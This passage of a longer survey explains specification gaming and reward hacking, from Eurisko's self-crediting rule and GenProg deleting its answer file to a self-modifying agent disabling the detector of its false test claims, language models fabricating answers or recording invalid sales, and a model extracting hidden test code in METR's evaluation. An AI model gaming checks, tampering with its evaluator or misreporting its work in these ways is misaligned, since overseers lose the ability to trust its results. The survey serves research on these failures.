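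For 1982 the organisers banned repairs during a battle, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless, and they closed other loopholes. Lenat (1983) describes two of these in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*. Under the old rules, Eurisko's fighters could carry their own launching equipment and discard it once under way, so they did not need a carrier. Warships could also serve as the fuel ships that each side had to hold back, then swap places with damaged ships at the front. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. One favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet. Eurisko won again, and Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

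The crew of 101 and the signature of H59 both satisfy the letter of a rule in a way that its author had not imagined. Lenat was pleased with the crew because, as he says, he wanted to win the tournament, not to advance real naval warfare. The organisers presumably wanted a contest that rewarded sensible ships, so for them the rulebook was a misspecified goal. Whether an exploit counts as specification gaming therefore depends on whose objective is being considered, and a search procedure cannot distinguish a welcome loophole from an unwelcome one.

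Lenat made that distinction himself. Every morning he read the results of the night's run, deleted rules he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the first victory about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. Because a person was part of the evaluator throughout, it is harder to tell how much good or harm the program would have done on its own.

### Four routes to an undeserved score

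In many of the classic failures, the program earns a high score without tampering with the evaluator, but the score measures only a stand-in for what the designers wanted. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described the best-known example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. People who play it try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned from the points. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

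The targets had probably worked well enough for human players, who mostly want to finish the race anyway. The program was rewarded only for points, much as the simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress and rode in loops to collect that reward.

A stand-in goal can also fail in a single movement. In *Reward Hacking*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, Hasegawa-Johnson describes a program that was supposed to learn to stack a red brick on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face. If both bricks are 5 centimetres tall, stacking them raises that face to 5 centimetres, but so does turning the red brick upside down on the table. The program learned to flip the brick, presumably because that was easier to find.

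Eurisko made a similar substitution when Lenat let it work on its own code. Lisp, the language he wrote it in, has one test for whether two things have the same contents and a faster one for whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko had a general rule for replacing a function with a faster one that could often do the same job, and it derived from this a rule to use the faster test wherever possible. A few of the replacements were improvements. Most introduced bugs, because Lenat had usually chosen the slower test for a reason. Unlike the boat in the lagoon, Eurisko received a signal that something was wrong, because the bugs led to errors it could register. It went on to define a class of functions that were fast but dangerous.

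In other cases the score measures the right thing but the simulated world is faulty. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. One concerns the artificial swimmers that Karl Sims bred in the 1990s. His simulator calculated their movement in small time steps, which was accurate enough for ordinary swimming but built up errors during very fast motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies rapidly, and the errors gave them free energy that let them swim at impossible speeds.

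Sims did want fast swimmers, so a better scoring function would not have helped. Lenat points out that a discovery program cannot get beyond the world its simulator defines. A program that experiments in a simulator built on Newton's physics may rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's. The swimmers show that evolution in a simulator can also exploit the simulator's mistakes, because inside it they work just like laws of nature.

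Some cases could fit either description. Hasegawa-Johnson also describes a program that learned to play pinball by getting the ball to a scoring switch and then nudging the table forever, so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over the switch. Points may have been a poor stand-in for skilful play, or they may have been exactly what the designers wanted and the simulation allowed too much nudging, since a real machine ends the turn of a player who shakes it too much.

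A program may also pass a test by deleting data the test depends on. GenProg, developed by Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues, repairs faulty software by evolving patches and keeping those that pass the most tests. According to Lehman and colleagues, some of its tests compared a program's output with the correct output stored in a text file. One patched program deleted that file. It was still broken, but it received a perfect score because there was no correct output left for it to differ from.

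When GenProg tried to repair a sorting program, the test checked only that the items in the output were in order. The evolved program returned an empty list, which has no items out of order. A stricter test, such as one that also required every original item to be present, would have prevented this. In the case of the deleted answer file, more tests of the same kind would not have helped, because a program that can delete one answer file can delete them all.

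H59 belongs to the remaining group, in which the program changes the evaluator or the records the evaluator relies on. The formula for worth stayed the same, but H59 supplied it with false evidence. The routes matter mainly because each needs its own repair.

| How the high score came about | Case | What the repair has to change | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured stand-in replaced the thing wanted | CoastRunners | The measure, for example by rewarding finishing position | The new measure may leave out something else |
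| The simulator had a flaw | Sims's swimmers | The simulator, or else test the results in the real world | There may be other flaws that nobody has found |
| The program destroyed what the test compared | GenProg | Who may delete the answer files, and how the test treats a missing one | The test may still accept an empty list |
| The program altered the evaluator's records | H59 | Access to the records and the code that reads them | A protected evaluator may measure the wrong thing |

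### Two systems that evolved programs in 2025

Systems that use language models to write the variations still depend on an evaluator, and in two prominent cases in 2025 the evaluator failed in ways already seen in earlier systems.

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved kernels for graphics chips. The company claimed that many of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Other programmers soon tried the published code, and one reported that a kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the version it was meant to replace. The company then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct results. It apologised, tightened the evaluation and said it would revise its paper.

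The programmed goal was sensible. A kernel had to be both correct and fast, as in AlphaEvolve. In practice, a kernel counted as correct if it passed the check, so a search that tested a great many kernels was also, unintentionally, a search for mistakes in the check. This case most resembles GenProg's deleted file, because the test still ran but no longer made the intended comparison.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions from which it creates new ones. On one benchmark, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. The paper also reports that some versions produced false claims of having run software tests. When the researchers scored versions on reducing these false claims, one got a perfect score by disabling the mechanism for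 detecting them. The researchers discovered this because they had kept a record of every change.

This closely resembles what H59 did more than forty years earlier. In both systems, the part that was supposed to improve had access to the evidence used to rate it. But the gain on the programming benchmark came from a separate score, so the false claims don't explain it. A system can improve on one measure and evade another in the same experiments, so a single case of gaming is not a reason to dismiss its other results.

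### Why the cases give no rate

One report is enough to show that a failure is possible and how it can happen. It disproves the claim that a program without intentions could not interfere with its own score, and it gives engineers a specific failure to guard against.

These case reports do not establish how often the failure occurs. Ten published cases could come from 100 runs or from a million. Lenat reports that in about 500 hours of work in mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. He does not report how many rules behaved like H59, so the rate cannot be calculated even for this one project.

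A rate of exploits also needs a unit, such as per candidate or per search. Suppose a search tries 10,000 candidates, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. If that candidate gets the top score, the search will keep it and may build on it. Someone who inspects random candidates could therefore judge an evaluator safe even though it looks unsafe to someone who inspects only winners.

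Published cases are an unreliable guide to how common gaming is. A boat that learned to finish its race would probably not have been written up, so gaming seems more common than it is. But people mostly notice extreme cases. H59 drew attention because its worth was 999, and the CUDA kernels did because a 150-fold speed-up is hard to believe. A rule that had reached a worth of 700 by the same method, or a kernel with a false gain of 20%, might have gone unnoticed. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

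### The dispute over AM

Readers must also decide how far to believe the reports, a question already raised by Lenat's earlier program AM (Automated Mathematician). Lenat gave AM 115 basic concepts, mostly about sets, and 243 heuristics for exploring them. As Johnson recounts, it arrived at numbers, then at arithmetic and prime numbers, and eventually at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Then the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it started to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

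Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a wider problem. They argued that much artificial intelligence research consisted of building large, impressive programs whose theoretical content nobody had clearly stated, so other researchers could not build on the work. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same journal, in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). They attributed most of the difficulties to miscommunication but conceded that the most serious came from heuristics the published account had left out. Lenat also acknowledged that some of the rules he had listed separately were combined in single large blocks of code, so by one count AM had about 150 rules, not 243. He argued in defence that later work had revealed why AM succeeded. AM altered short pieces of Lisp, and because Lisp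 is closely related to mathematics, a small change to the code for one mathematical idea often gave the code for another. Lenat had already written that, seen in this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

That explanation is plausible, and it also accounts for the decline, since the definitions grew longer as AM ran and changes to long definitions rarely make sense. But accepting it means granting the critics' main point. Readers of the original account could not have told how much AM's results depended on the choice of programming language.

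Ken Haase at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology went further and rebuilt parts of both programs. In a preliminary working paper, *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) examines AM's celebrated step from sets to numbers. The step depended on a single rule, which AM used only once. The rule replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so a list of three items became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers". AM went on to define addition and multiplication on them, but Haase argues that the connection between the lists and the general idea of number came from Lenat.

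Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success because its behaviour was new and interesting, but a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. This is a little hard on Lenat, who did try to explain AM's problems. Haase considered those attempts a novelty in a field that usually dropped its projects after brief fame. But Lenat was explaining his own program, and even a good explanation by a program's author is a weaker check than an experiment by somebody else.

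The same doubts apply to H59, and accounts of it differ in detail. In Lenat's paper it put its name on valuable conjectures, and in Johnson's article it put its name on concepts. A wiki page on LessWrong, an online forum, describes a rule of this kind that put its name on other useful heuristics. All three versions seem to originate with Lenat, so they are not independent evidence.

Still, the story of H59 requires less trust than the story of AM's discoveries. To believe that AM discovered numbers, a reader has to know how much of the result came from the program, how much from its programming language and how much from Lenat's choice of a name. For H59, the reader only has to accept that Eurisko rewarded rules whose names appeared in a slot and that rules could write in that slot. Those two features would make the failure possible, even if Lenat misremembered how it happened. His report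 would be much weaker evidence for a claim about how capable Eurisko was.

The CUDA kernels were easier to check than Eurisko because Sakana AI had released them and other people could time them. Outsiders could not check Eurisko this way for decades. According to LessWrong, the source code of both AM and Eurisko turned up in the Stanford AI Laboratory archives after Lenat died in 2023.

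## Experiments that vary the goal or the strength of the learner

If a boat in a racing game learns to drive in circles, the cause is probably its score, but it could also be the learning method or bad luck. Researchers can find out by training many boats and changing one thing at a time. They can correct the score and keep everything else the same, or keep the faulty score and use a more capable learner. As in the gridworld with the box, they also write down the real objective as a second score that the learner never receives. Because the researchers choose the fault, the simulated world and the real objective, these experiments can show what a faulty goal causes but not how often designers write one.

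### Nine faulty goals and larger networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic study of this kind. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a reward strengthens the ones that score well. Their programs worked in four simulated worlds:

- A highway, where the program controls the acceleration of some of the cars.
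- An epidemic in a city modelled on Austin, Texas, where the program tightens, loosens or keeps the current restrictions each day.
- A patient with type 1 diabetes, for whom the program chooses an insulin dose every five minutes.
- Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

Each world had a reward for the real objective and at least one faulty version, with nine faulty versions in all. Some faulty versions used the right factors but gave them the wrong weights. Others left a factor out, replaced it with something else, or measured only part of the road.

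Pan and colleagues varied the strength of the learner mainly through the size of its neural network. Depending on the environment, the largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. They trained every network on a faulty reward, then scored it on both that reward and the true one.

| World | Real objective | Fault in the programmed goal | Did the real score fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
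|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Highway | Same | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Highway | Same | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Highway | Same | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Low economic, health and political costs | Health cost weighted too low | No | No |
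| Epidemic | Same | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Movement weighted too low | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Low expected cost of treatment | Medical risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case is the highway experiment, in which the programmed goal was average speed instead of commute time. The program controlled a car that had to join the main road from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but large networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

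Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty cars each have 10 kilometres to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, everyone averages 50 km/h and arrives in 12 minutes. If it stops, the other nineteen drive at 60 km/h and arrive in 10 minutes, while its passengers need two hours. Stopping raises the average speed from 50 to 57 km/h, but it also raises the average commute from 12 to 15.5 minutes.

The office robot in the earlier example did harm gradually, as it shifted its time from watering to cleaning minute by minute. On the highway, networks above a certain size used a different strategy, and the real score dropped sharply. Tests on only the smaller networks would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad networks automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that people had already approved. They tested several such detectors on five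 tasks, and each did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

Larger networks are not always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied the learner's strength in other ways. On the highway, finer control of acceleration gave the program about the same programmed reward but a lower real score. In the epidemic, more testing of the population gave the program better information but slightly lowered the real score. Longer training did harm in Riverraid, although the table lists no harm there. The programmed goal gave too little weight to smooth movement, and both scores rose at first before the real one fell. A faulty goal that looks safe when researchers vary one kind of strength can therefore still do harm when they vary another.

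In most of the cases, the programmed and real scores had a strong positive correlation, but this does not show that the faulty goal is safe. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 runs of one network at a time. A network may do well on both scores on an easy day and badly on both on a hard day, which would produce a positive correlation even if another network did better on the programmed score and worse on the real one every day.

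Because the world, the fault and the training method stayed the same while the network grew, these results are good evidence that a stronger learner can make a faulty goal more harmful. The researchers invented the faults, so five cases out of nine does not give a failure rate. Goals with wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, while goals that left something out or measured something else did harm in four out of five. This pattern fits the theorem about omitted attributes, but nine cases are too few to establish it.

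Two of the five harmful cases also depend on a debatable real objective. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient with little money, pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, the safer treatment costs more if preventing one visit takes over about 4,200 extra units, though many patients would still choose it. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. A public health official might call that an improvement, but the network's score on the real objective fell because people may resent restrictions before they see anyone fall ill.

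A faulty goal can also be harmless. In one version of Riverraid, the program earned its reward by staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more ordinary game points as they passed checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

### A correct reward and a coin that moved

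In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) left the reward correct and changed the training levels. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else affects the score. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After the agent had practised on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, they put the coin in random places and watched where the agent went.

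The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so training had not favoured one over the other.

This is hard to see from the success rate alone. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50% of levels, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often. One of their pictures shows the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

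The developers were testing their own proprietary method, in which an agent explores the new levels without any reward and forms two guesses about what the reward was for. A person then looks at two pictures and picks the one that shows success. After that one choice and some further practice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This supports the diagnosis, because the agent improved once it had a way to tell the coin from the wall. It is weaker evidence that the method would work elsewhere, since the developers tested it on a single game.

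Changing the training levels also helped. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of them, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and that agent could find coins anywhere. The reward was the same throughout, so the failure came from the coin's consistent position in the original training levels.

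A little variety in training does not always fix the problem. In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues instead varied the cheese's position within a small region near that corner, the mouse still tended to head for the corner in later tests. It learned to look for the cheese only after they made the region quite large.

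Another of their games shows that the two goals need not match perfectly in training. The agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. Chests were plentiful in training and keys were scarce, so collecting every key was a good plan. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

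CoinRun also bears on whether trained systems pursue their score, and its agent did not, at least in the new levels. The agent had an actor and a critic, like the pole balancer, and Langosco and colleagues examined them separately. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent that maximized its critic's estimates would have stopped near the wall, but this one went through it all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had trained together on a correct reward, and each had learned a different substitute for it.

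The experiment shows that more skill at dodging enemies would not have led the agent to the coin, because the agent, unlike the robot at the shut door, could get wherever it tried to go. It does not show whether the agent was aiming for the right-hand side or just had a habit of moving right.

### Evolved programs on tests the search never used

Programs that evolve can also learn something that holds only in training. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* presents EvoTrace, a collection of complete records from 121 evolutionary searches. Pelleriti and colleagues used four frameworks, five language models and 16 tasks, of which six were mathematical problems and ten came from AtCoder programming contests. Each search had 100 rounds to improve its program.

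In the contests, each search received its score on a public set of tests, and its programmed goal was to raise that score. AtCoder ranks contestants on a private set. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs that had set new public records during each search, this time on the private tests. If the private score fell while the public score rose, the search had overfitted, meaning it had adapted to peculiarities of the public tests. The "go to the west end, then walk east" rule failed in the same way when the street changed.

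They could make this comparison for 30 combinations of framework and problem. According to the paper's text, two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. Its own table of counts puts three above that line:

| Framework | Problems scored | Both scores rose | Private score fell | Share overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 38% |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14% |
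| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 33% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 33% |

The nine losses varied widely in size, which these shares don't show. Six were under 70 rating points, some of them only one or three points, and the other three were large. On the contest problem ahc024, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 private rating points over its starting program, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. Both had improved on the public tests.

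These results do not show that OpenEvolve is the safer framework. It lost 1,995 points on another problem, and ShinkaEvolve gained 2,194 on a third. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the framework did. With so few searches per combination, chance could also explain much of the difference between the frameworks. Whichever framework is better, a public gain can hide a large private loss.

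The records also suggest that a longer search is not always a stronger one. About 30% of the lines that a typical search added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier, and in 118 of the 121 searches this share grew as the search went on. On the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a search and tuned only their numbers, using a standard method that needed 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole search. On one geometry problem, 100 rounds of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

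None of this is specification gaming if the user only wants a high score on a mathematical problem. But a user who wants new algorithms, and takes a rising score as evidence of them, may instead be getting better settings for an old algorithm.

### Changing only the tests

Overfitted programs score too well because the tests are too narrow. To measure how much this matters in training, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same small code-writing language model twice, once with weak tests and once with better ones.

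Both versions trained on the same 250 programming tasks, with the same random seeds and the same amount of computing. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards.

Some wrong programs passed the original tests. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the largest number comes last in all three tests. A program that returns the last number would pass all three. Random marking errors tend to average out over a long training run, but this error rewards the same wrong program whenever the model writes it.

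The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the version with the better tests finished only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks. According to Zhang's analysis, a true gap above 0.75 points is unlikely. The model with the faulty reward therefore learned about as much as the other, and the weak tests mainly made the measurement less accurate.

Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger set. About 48% were definitely wrong. The larger set was the better evaluator, but failing it did not prove that a program was wrong.

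The wrong programs were about as common in the first steps of training as later, and the model had written the same wrong answers before training began. The weak tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the model already made and not taught it to look for new ones. Stronger models may behave differently. Zhang used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and only 400 training steps, and makes no claim beyond that scale.

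*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds for language models of up to 14 billion parameters. These environments have a visible reward and a hidden performance score, and are designed so that the two can diverge. Training reliably raised the reward, but hidden performance did not improve and sometimes got worse. Changes to the prompts and the training method did not remove the gap.

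The two results are compatible. In Zhang's tasks, a correct program also passes the weak tests, so a model can usually earn its reward by writing one. The gridworlds deliberately put reward and safety in conflict. How much harm a faulty evaluator does probably depends on how often the rewarded behaviour differs from the wanted behaviour, and neither experiment measures that for the tasks people give these models at work.

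### Changing the model or its instructions

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied existing models, mostly from 2025, instead of training new ones. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model had to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The checking program tested only whether each answer was present and correctly formatted. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program, noticed this, and made up a summary of a nonexistent article.

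In another setting, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In a third, a customer service assistant was supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measured whether it left the link out more often with angry customers than with friendly ones.

Every leading model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often. This comparison does not show why, because models from different companies differ in many ways.

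A better comparison used four pairs of models in which developers had trained the second from the first, mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In every pair, the second model gamed its tasks more often, at a rate 32% to 170% higher than the first model's. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used coding problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and also finds much more gaming after reinforcement learning.

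This is fairly good evidence that something in the later training increases gaming, but it does not show what. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see the training data of the leading models, so they do not know whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Some of the earlier models also had trouble getting far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything, so part of the increase may come from greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat.

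They also varied how much reasoning a model did before it acted. All six models they compared gamed their tasks more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also gamed more at low effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed their tasks as often or more often with no reasoning, so gaming does not simply increase with reasoning.

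Changing the instructions had a larger effect in some settings. Models told not to record invalid sales almost stopped recording them. When models were told to skip any task they could not do, made-up answers for the empty file fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. The instructions worked less well in coding tasks where one test required a wrong answer. The sales instruction named the exact exploit, which a designer can do only after thinking of it, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such prohibitions to have weaker effects in ordinary use.

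In the coding tasks, a model that writes code to satisfy a wrong test may be cheating, or it may be following a reasonable reading of the task, which is to pass every test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some settings may be ambiguous in this way, but point out that in most settings at least one model rarely took the exploit, so it was possible to work out the intended behaviour.

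*SpecBench* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that stronger learners do more harm. It gives coding agents public tests and then measures how much worse their programs do on held-out ones. Nearly all the models did well on the public tests. The stronger models, as measured by a general knowledge exam, had smaller drops on the held-out tests, but even the best did worse on them.

The likely explanation is that greater ability can help a model find an exploit, as on the highway, but can also help it do the job properly, so that it has less need of one. A weak programmer who cannot design a whole system may write code that passes each public test separately but fails when the parts have to work together. Pan and colleagues set up their tasks so that the best-scoring behaviour differed from the wanted one, whereas in *SpecBench* a model that follows the full specification passes both sets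 of tests. Greater ability should therefore do more harm when doing the job properly cannot earn the top score than when it can.

### One set of runs and three ways to score cheating

When a model games its tests, people can misjudge how capable it is. In June METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

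METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

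METR then calculated the time horizon from the same attempts under three rules.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly affect a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts eight long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 38% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 60% if those attempts are left out. Because the time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two.

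None of the three scoring rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without the exploit. Counting cheating as success credits it with work it did not do. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test results OpenAI had shared and on the general trend.

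METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how much the model cheats, which agrees with the experiments on instructions. A lower rate in a later model would be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

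## Experiments that place an unforeseen obstacle

To study how a system can fail even with the right goal, researchers leave the programmed goal unchanged and add an obstacle that the system's designers did not prepare it for. For example, a cleaning robot may meet a shut door and have no way to reach its goal. The outcome depends largely on what the system can change. Some systems can change nothing, some can choose among stored behaviours, and some have an outside agent that rewrites their rules. A few can revise their estimate of what their designers wanted.

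### A Go program that does not learn during play

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players. Its network does not change during play, so it does not learn from its opponents.

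In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training, then passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Once they knew about the attack, Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

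They then retrained the adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. For most of a typical lost game, its estimated chance of winning was above 99%, and this often collapsed only one move before the capture.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

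More search makes KataGo harder to beat but does not make it safe. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of games. This is probably because the search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

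In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In the first of these two, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. For the second, the researchers built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, because KataGo's developer suspected that the usual kind evaluated groups by local patterns that fail on large groups.

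| Defence | What the new attack did | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Captured a large ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | Same attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | Captured a ring in a slightly different way | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same, to December 2023 | Induced KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same, to May 2024 | Captured a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
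| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captured a ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Captured a ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained one more adversary against the program that had been through nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defence. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defended program also beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, so it had learned to resist the attacks it had met, but this did not carry over to new ones.

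People find the different rings about equally easy to handle, but each variation was apparently close to a new problem for the network, even after many training games with rings. Minsky's simple learning systems had the same difficulty with new situations. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training method is the cause, because a program that only plays a copy of itself may never learn to judge rings properly.

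KataGo's goal, to win at Go, was correct throughout, and its great skill in ordinary games did not protect it from these attacks. But these experiments measure the worst case. The ring adversary took 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training to find the weakness, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in the three years since KataGo's release. The win rates therefore don't measure how often KataGo fails against opponents who are not looking for its weaknesses.

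### A damaged robot with a map of gaits

A walking robot that breaks a leg still has the right goal, but its usual gait no longer works. Engineers commonly give such robots sensors to diagnose the damage and a plan for each diagnosis, which fails when the damage is a kind they did not foresee. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that has a large store of different ways to walk instead of a diagnosis and a plan for each kind of damage.

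A gait on this robot is a set of 36 numbers that control its joints. The designers also describe each gait by six simpler numbers, the share of time that each leg touches the ground, in steps of a quarter from 0 to 1. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types of gait. Before the robot goes anywhere, a program fills in a map of these types using a simulation:

1. It generates random gaits and simulates each one to find its type and speed.
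2. It stores the fastest gait of each type.
3. It copies a stored gait at random, alters the copy slightly and simulates it.
4. It stores the copy if no faster gait of the same type is already there, and returns to step 3.

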